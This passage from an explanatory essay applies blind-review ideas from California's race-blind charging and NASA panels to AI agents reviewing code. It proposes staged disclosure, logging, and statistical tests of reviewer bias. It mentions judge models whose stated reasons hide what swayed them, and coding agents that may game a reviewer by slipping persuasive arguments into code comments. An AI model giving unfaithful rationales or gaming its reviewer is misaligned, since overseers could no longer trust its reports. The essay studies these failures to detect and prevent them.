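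One objection to hiding race is that some prosecutors deliberately use it to correct for unfairness elsewhere. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight?* describes a study by the law professor Hannah Shaffer of 336,000 court cases in North Carolina. Black defendants with criminal records went to prison less often than white defendants whose cases looked similar when the prosecutor believed that racial bias was behind racial disparities in the justice system. Shaffer warns that hiding race could stop such prosecutors from offsetting disparities, much as anonymous résumés stopped some French employers from making allowances for minority candidates.

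The objection is weaker against a two-stage process, because California's prosecutors learn the suspect's race before they make the final decision. But a prosecutor who dropped a case for this reason would have to explain it in writing, and might prefer to let the charge stand. Also, Shaffer's result is about prison, not the decision to charge.

Public defenders complain more broadly that bias enters before the prosecutor sees anything. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases come from overpoliced, predominantly Black and brown neighbourhoods. Redaction can't correct for bias in whom the police chose to arrest.

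### Who pays for the first stage

The law provided no funding, and in 2025 San Francisco's district attorney reported needing another $1.4 million to start. That June, the city of Sacramento and two counties took the matter to the Commission on State Mandates, which decides when California must repay local governments for new duties.

Their costs varied widely. Santa Clara County got the redaction software free but still estimated $4.3 million for the 2025–26 financial year, because it had to pay staff and contractors to connect the software to its other systems. Sutter County, which is much smaller, bought a commercial service and expected to spend $21,120. The claimants estimated the statewide cost at $50 million.

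The state's Department of Finance asked the Commission on State Mandates not to cover crimes that offices may exclude, and the claimants agreed they weren't asking for this. In August 2026, the commission approved the claim six to none, for costs from July 2023 onwards. The argument then moved to the details, and in November the commission published proposed rules for reimbursement.

The ruling covers redacting the narrative but not the rest of the report, which the law doesn't require offices to redact. An office short of money therefore has a reason to redact as little as possible. The ruling also doesn't cover the second review, since prosecutors always had to do that. Offices that use the lab's software say blind charging adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case, but this figure is anecdotal.

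### Whether the second stage may overturn the first

NASA's panels can't change their first verdict, while California's prosecutors can change theirs in either direction if they explain why. Each rule suits the question reviewers answer in the second stage. NASA's panels first judge whether the project is good and then whether this team can carry it out. A weak team is a reason not to fund a good project, but it doesn't make the project bad, so the panel has no need to revise its rating. California's prosecutors answer the same question twice, and it would be wrong to hold them to their first decision when the complete file may include a video that clears the suspect.

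California's rule gives less protection against bias. In the experiment on the risk of reoffending, details that people saw late affected their conclusions about as much as details they saw early. The written explanation is meant to discourage this, but prosecutors see the suspect's race and all the other new evidence at the same time. According to Poggio, prosecutors have found that this gives them some leeway, partly because they can cite the additional evidence. A change of mind is therefore weak evidence about the influence of race. That influence would be easier to isolate if prosecutors saw the other evidence first, recorded a decision, and then learned the suspect's race.

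In the online shop's case, the author's explanation is more like the prosecutor's video than like NASA's document on expertise, because it could show that the first verdict was wrong. The reviewing agent should be able to change its verdict, but the shop needs to decide what counts as a good enough reason.

In the earlier example with models A and B, one blind check rejected 49 good and 14 bad changes by A, and 40 good and 140 bad ones by B. Suppose the agent then reads the authors' explanations and may approve any change whose explanation convinces it, and that it approves 50% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. Now suppose a stricter rule requires evidence that doesn't depend on the author's word, and the agent approves 40% of the good changes and 1% of the bad ones.

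| What can reverse a rejection | Author | Good changes rescued | Bad changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation | A | 25 | 1 |
| A convincing explanation | B | 20 | 14 |
| Independent evidence | A | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| Independent evidence | B | 16 | 1 |

With A's changes, even the loose rule works well, because most of the changes the first stage rejected were good. With B's changes, the loose rule does more harm than good once a false approval is about 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection. The stricter rule does more harm than good only once a false approval is about 11 times as bad. For code that handles payments, the shop might reasonably decide that no explanation can overturn a rejection of one of B's changes, and send the change back for revision.

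These figures cover only the rejected changes. The second stage can also reveal a defect in a change the agent had approved, for instance when the author's logs include a failed test. Giving only rejected changes a second look could only add approvals, while giving one only to approved changes, as NASA does with highly rated proposals, could only add rejections. The shop should limit the second stage to one group only if it wants that effect.

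### A procedure for an AI reviewer

The shop could run the review as follows, using the items that the engineer sorted earlier.

1. The engineer writes down the question, assigns each item to a stage, and decides what evidence can change a verdict. A program holds the second-stage items so that the reviewing agent can't open them early.
2. The agent receives the task statement, the acceptance tests, the change and the current files of the repository. It lists every defect it finds, with an input that triggers the defect, how serious it is and how confident the agent is. It then approves or rejects the change. It can add questions, but it can't postpone the verdict until it has the answers.
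3. The program saves this report where no agent can edit it. Any later change goes into a new entry.
4. The program reveals the author's test logs, and the agent records what it would now add or withdraw.
5. The program reveals the author's explanation, preferably as a checklist of claims, and the agent does the same again.
6. The program works out the final verdict from the remaining defects by a fixed rule, such as rejecting any change with a serious defect. The agent can't approve a change just because it has formed a better impression of it.

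Separating the fourth and fifth steps avoids California's problem of revealing everything at once. If the agent withdraws a defect after seeing the logs but before seeing the explanation, the explanation can't have been the reason.

The agent must state a reason for every change to the list. To add a defect, it must give an input that triggers it, as in the first stage. To withdraw one, it must point to something other than the author's word, such as a test result, a line in the repository or the payment provider's documentation. Downgrading a defect from serious to minor should count as withdrawing it, because otherwise the agent could approve a change without formally dropping any objection. Withdrawing a high-confidence defect also requires the second agent's check described earlier.

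In the double-charge example, suppose the engineer forgot to mention the provider's 60-second rule in the task statement. In the first stage, the agent reports with high confidence that two orders for the same amount share a reference number, and includes a failing test. It also reports, with low confidence, that the 60-second wait looks like a mistake. It rejects the change. In the second stage, the agent reads the explanation, which includes the provider's rule and an argument that the account number and the amount identify every payment. The agent finds the rule in the provider's documentation and withdraws its objection to the wait. The test still fails despite the argument about account numbers, so the agent keeps that defect on its list and still rejects the change.

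The items the engineer marked "never", including the author's identity, stay hidden in both stages. Google's reviewers could reveal an author's name on request, and the shop could allow something similar if a person approved each request.

The author's identity matters more when the author still has work to do. If an agent proposes to move the shop's customer records to a new database over several weeks, the shop also needs to know whether it can trust that agent to finish the job. Like NASA, the shop can have somebody else grade the agent's track record separately after the plan is rated.

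The log should contain the exact text the agent saw at each stage, the model's version, both verdicts, and every change with the evidence for it. It should also list the changes that skipped the blind stage, and why. The program can record the author's identity in a field that no reviewer sees, so the operator can check later whether some authors benefit more often from the second look. California collects data on suspects' race in a similar way.

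### Whether to use a separate instance

California requires the same prosecutor for both stages. If a second prosecutor took over, a different decision might only mean that the two disagreed. When the first prosecutor is no longer available, the new one has to start again with the redacted report.

An AI reviewer can judge again without the earlier conversation. A fresh session with the same version of the model is as capable as the first, but has only the information the program passes to it. This also removes NASA's worry about resubmissions, because an agent can read an author's explanation today and review a new version of the change blind tomorrow, as long as it has no memory between sessions.

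Continuing in the same session is simpler, but the agent may defend what it has already written, much as models judged code more leniently when they had written it earlier in the same conversation. A fresh session that sees the first verdict might also be influenced by it, since several judge models gave lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low earlier score.

A sensible compromise is to use a fresh session and give it the defects and their triggering inputs, but not the verdict or the confidence ratings. The program keeps the ratings and can still use them to identify which withdrawals need another check. The experiments described so far didn't compare these arrangements for a second stage, so the shop should try both on changes with known defects. A different model might find more defects, but it would be more useful as a second blind reviewer, because using it in the second stage would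 bring back the problem that California's rule avoids.

### How the procedure fails

Most failures leave traces in the log.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The first-stage files give away hidden information | The first report names the author or repeats a phrase from the explanation |
| The first verdict becomes a formality | The agent often rejects changes for vague defects and withdraws them later |
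| The agent clings to its first verdict | It keeps defects that a test or a document has disproved |
| The explanation wins the agent over | It withdraws defects although the triggering inputs still cause errors |
| Staff send awkward changes around the blind stage | The share of skipped changes rises |

The second failure is more likely if the agent knows it will get another look. A human reviewer usually knows the procedure, but the shop can keep it from the agent by not mentioning the second stage in the first session's prompt.

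A log in which the agent never revises its verdict is harder to interpret. The agent may keep its first verdict whatever it reads, or the material shown in the second stage may contain nothing it needs. The engineer can find out by adding a few changes that look wrong without a fact given in their explanations. If the agent approves these after reading the explanations, it is using them properly, and the other explanations probably add little. The shop could then drop the second stage to save its cost.

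Frequent reversals are also ambiguous, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To check for this, the program can run the second stage on a sample of code changes without revealing anything new. If the agent withdraws nearly as many defects as it does with the explanation, the explanation isn't causing most of the withdrawals.

The operator shouldn't rely on the agent's stated reasons to detect bias, since judge models swayed by invented labels almost never mentioned the labels. An agent could withdraw a defect report because the explanation sounded expert, then cite a document that doesn't settle the matter. A program can rerun the input that triggered the defect, which is a better test than asking the agent why it changed its mind.

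The log can't show defects that the agent missed in both stages. The shop will learn about those only from thorough checks of a random sample or from customers after the release.

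## Testing whether a disclosure rule improves verdicts

The log of a two-stage review shows when the agent changes its verdict, but not whether hiding the explanation led to better verdicts. To find that out, the shop's engineer has to check that the explanation is hidden, then compare the reviewer's verdicts with and without it.

### Can the reviewer guess what is hidden?

The guess rate is the share of blinded reviews in which the reviewer still identifies the author. It is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose model A writes 80% of the shop's changes. A reviewer that always answers "A" is right 80% of the time without reading any code. If the real reviewer scores 85%, it has closed only a quarter of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

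The engineer should ask for the guess in a separate session with exactly the files the reviewer gets, because asking during the review would make the reviewer think about the author.

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences in 2016 to name any author they thought they could identify. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Most reviewers didn't guess, but 72% to 85% of the reviews with a guess named an author correctly.

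Language models can often identify authors from much less. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested two older open models on more than 12,000 papers published after the models' training data ended. The models saw only a paper's title and abstract, and had to pick its last author from a list of five researchers in the same field. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%. Twenty graduate researchers, who each did the same task for five papers, were right 11% of the time.

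Those researchers' 11% is worse than random guessing, so chance is a fairer baseline, and the models did about twice as well as chance. The result also depends heavily on the other four names. Qwen's success rate rose to 69% when they came from unrelated fields, and Llama's fell to 37% when they were more closely matched experts. The figures from 2016 aren't directly comparable, because those reviewers had the whole paper but no list of names, and they didn't have to guess.

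Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote 120 new papers on language technology from their text, without internet access or a list of candidates. It named at least one author for 46% of the papers.

Part of this success comes from matching topics to the researchers who work on them. In a check on 34 papers, the team asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on a paper's problem, without asking who wrote the paper. It named an author of 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and of 53% when given the title and abstract. When it tried to identify the author from the full text, it succeeded for 76%.

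At the shop, the reviewer would have to recognise another model's work. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reported that ten models did little better or worse than chance (10%) at identifying which of them had written a text. A year later, Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For models from eight other companies, it was right only 35% of the time, and it almost never identified the exact version of a recent model. The team didn't test code, so the engineer would have to test whether the reviewer can recognise who wrote it, and repeat the test whenever the reviewing model changes.

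### What a partly failed blind is worth

If reviewers can guess the author 25% of the time, blinding keeps three-quarters of its protection, assuming that a correct guess affects a review as much as seeing the name and that all authors are equally easy to guess. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can name the author when asked may not infer who wrote the code while reviewing it.

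The second assumption is too optimistic. At PLDI, one of the 2016 conferences, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses. Desai and colleagues also tested Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 conference. It identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

Blinding can leave most of the bias in place even when the average guess rate looks tolerable, because reviewers may recognise some proposers much more often than others. Suppose half the proposers are famous, and a famous name adds 0.4 points to a score while an unknown name adds nothing. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the famous proposers and none of the others, the overall guess rate is 40%, but blinding removes only 20% of the bias. The engineer should therefore calculate the guess rate separately for each proposer.

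Acceptance rates are a poor guide to whether recognising the authors affected verdicts. PLDI accepted 22% of the papers with at least one correct guess about the authors, 25% of those with only wrong guesses, and 7% of those with no guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be more willing to attach a well-known name to a paper they like, which would produce this pattern without favouritism.

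Paraphrasing a text doesn't reliably hide who wrote it. When another model rewrote texts to disguise their authors' style, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers.

### Changing one item at a time

The engineer can measure any item's influence by running pairs of fresh sessions that differ only in that item and counting how often the verdict changes. Researchers used the same method to audit the influence of authors' names.

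As with second-stage reversals, this count needs a control in which the input stays the same. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used this control with four small models that chose between pairs of answers. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model, so the order was clearly responsible. But if a reviewer reverses 8% of its verdicts on a plain repeat and 11% when the author's name changes, the name accounts for only about three percentage points.

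Verdict changes are worth counting in each direction. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs twice, once giving only a verdict and once also explaining any problem and proposing a fix. The experiment varied what the reviewers had to write rather than what they saw, but the same method applies to disclosure. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on programs labelled correct, 158 changed from approval to rejection and 22 from rejection to approval. Random inconsistency would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the longer task made the reviewers harsher. A disclosed item could also change many verdicts equally in both directions, which an average would hide.

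The reviewer's stated reasons are no substitute for testing the rule, since they were unreliable in the experiment with invented labels. In another test, reported in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), models explained why a patient was ineligible for a clinical trial. The researchers then edited the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied. The best of the ordinary models changed its decision in only 65% of the cases.

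Useful information should change verdicts, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. For example, the shop's agent was right to withdraw its objection to the 60-second wait.

A reviewer can also change its verdicts too rarely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a model to write two answers for each grading criterion, one that met it and one that broke it, so the judge's verdict should have changed every time. The verdict changed correctly in 38% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 44% and moved in the wrong direction in 18%. If an item hardly affects a reviewer's verdicts, the reviewer may be fair, or it may respond little to anything it is shown.

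### Counting errors on work with known answers

To test whether hiding an item helps, the engineer needs proposals of known quality, such as code changes that have been in use long enough for their defects to show. The reviewer judges each proposal twice, once with the item and once without it, in a fresh session. Uchida did the same with two groups of human reviewers.

The figures in the next table are invented. They describe a reviewer that judges 1,000 proposals, 200 of them bad, with and without seeing the proposer's reasoning.

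| Rule | Good proposals wrongly rejected (of 800) | Bad proposals wrongly approved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 160 | 20 |
| Reasoning shown | 64 | 40 |

Hiding the reasoning prevents 20 false approvals but causes 96 more false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than 4.8 times (96/20) as much harm as a false rejection. Showing the reasoning produces fewer errors in total, 104 against 180, but that count gives a false approval that exposes a card number the same weight as a false rejection that wastes an afternoon.

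The break-even point also depends on how many proposals are bad. With the same error rates, it would be 1.2 if half the proposals were bad and about 23 if 5% were. An engineer who tests the reviewer on equal numbers of good and bad proposals should therefore apply the error rates to the shop's actual proportion of bad proposals before comparing costs.

The "known" answers can be wrong too. In Farrag's experiment, asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix seemed to raise the rate of false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. Further checks showed that many of the programs labelled correct had real defects, which the reviewers had often described accurately. With corrected labels, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%, so the apparent increase shrank by more than half.

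The corrected figures may make the reviewers look better than they were, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that at least one reviewer had rejected. A defective program that every reviewer approved could keep its "correct" label, and those approvals would then be counted as correct. An engineer should therefore also recheck a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the label.

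### How many proposals the test needs

A small test can easily miss a difference that matters. Suppose the reviewer approves 80% of good proposals under one rule and 90% under another. The usual formula for the number of good proposals needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The result is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196, or about 200 good proposals per condition. Telling 85% from 90% would take nearly 700.

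The test also needs about 200 bad proposals per condition to tell a 10% rate of false approvals from a 20% rate. If one proposal in five is bad, the engineer would have to collect 1,000 to get that many. It is easier to add bad proposals to the test and correct for the real mix afterwards.

The formula applies when each rule is tested on different proposals. Fewer proposals are needed if the reviewer judges the same ones under both rules, because differences between proposals cancel out. For example, if 12% of the verdicts on good proposals change from rejection to approval under the second rule and 2% change the other way, about 110 good proposals are enough to detect the ten-point difference.

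Judging the same proposals repeatedly doesn't make up for having too few proposals. One of the benchmarks Farrag used contained 533 pairs of correct and faulty programs but only 91 tasks. A reviewer that misunderstood one task could repeat the mistake on about six pairs, and the test would count each as a separate error.

The engineer should also decide in advance how large a difference would justify changing the rule. Farrag chose five percentage points. Under the original labels, false rejections increased by an estimated 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 6.7. Because the interval extends below five, the experiment showed an increase but did not establish that it reached Farrag's threshold.

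### Stricter or more accurate?

Signal detection theory, which includes the threshold model used earlier for fingerprint examiners, can tell a reviewer that has become more accurate from one that has only become stricter. Let H be the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects and F the share of good proposals that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

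sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling good proposals from bad ones, and a lower c means the reviewer is stricter.

| Rule in the invented example | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | d′ | c |
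|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning shown | 80% | 8% | 2.25 | +0.28 |

A test with 1,000 proposals is too small to distinguish the two values of d′, but the criterion clearly differs. Seeing the reasoning mainly made this reviewer more lenient. The engineer could therefore show the reasoning and set a stricter pass mark. If the reviewer again caught 90% of the bad proposals, the model predicts that it would wrongly reject about 134 good ones, compared with 160 when the reasoning was hidden.

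Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Five models used excerpts from customers' reviews to check restaurant recommendations against requirements such as a low price. The researchers varied only the account accompanying each recommendation, from none to a long one saying that everything had been verified. When the excerpts didn't identify the restaurant, the longest account raised the models' rejection rate for correct recommendations from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall, which means the models became more inclined to reject recommendations but no worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

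The reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations in every condition, so a detailed account could add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues calculate that it would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection, assuming that half the recommendations were wrong. If one in five were wrong, as in the invented example, the same reviewer error rates would raise that ratio to 60. The result might differ for errors that are harder to see.

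Labelling each excerpt with its restaurant was another remedy, besides hiding the account. With the longest account, the labels cut false rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. The other two models, both versions of Claude Opus, had reacted much less to the accounts in the first place.

The wording of the prompt can also change how strict a reviewer is. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to make models readier to give one answer mainly moved the criterion, with little consistent effect on d′. The engineer should therefore keep the instructions identical in both conditions, because a sentence such as "the author's reasoning has been removed" might by itself make the reviewer stricter.

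The formulas for d′ and c assume that the reviewer's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. A method with fewer assumptions is to ask the reviewer how likely each proposal is to be bad. The engineer then tries every cutoff for rejection and plots the share of bad proposals rejected against the share of good ones rejected. The area under this curve, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes as a measure of sensitivity, equals the chance that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen bad proposal as more likely to be bad than a randomly chosen good one. Hiding an item has made the reviewer more accurate if it raises the curve, but only stricter or more lenient if it moves the reviewer to another point on the same curve.

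### When the result goes out of date

A disclosure rule that helps one version of a model reviewer may not help the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares older and newer versions of three open models as judges. Switching versions changed which items ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did.

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to tell whether the reviewer or the work has changed. The engineer sets aside a fixed set of proposals with human verdicts, and the reviewer regularly judges some of them again. Since the proposals and human verdicts stay the same, a lasting shift in the reviewer's scores must come from a change in the reviewer. If the reviewer judges these proposals with and without the hidden item, the engineer can also see whether the disclosure rule still helps.

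A fixed collection can't show that proposers have adapted. If training rewards the shop's coding agents for winning approval and the reviewer doesn't see their explanations, the agents may start putting their arguments in code comments. A rising approval rate is a warning sign if thorough checks of a random sample still find as many bad changes as before. The engineer can then delete the persuasive comments from some recent changes and see whether the reviewer still approves them.

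Planted errors can make a reviewer look better than it is. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs from code written by language models, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. A planted bug often changes a single symbol, while a real one may sit in code that looks right throughout. The models rejected correct designs about equally often in the real-bug and planted-bug tests.

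If the shop used only planted defects, it might find that the reviewer catches nearly all of them with or without the author's explanation, and conclude that hiding the explanation prevents no false approvals. It should also test the reviewer on defects that customers or later checks found, and report those results separately.
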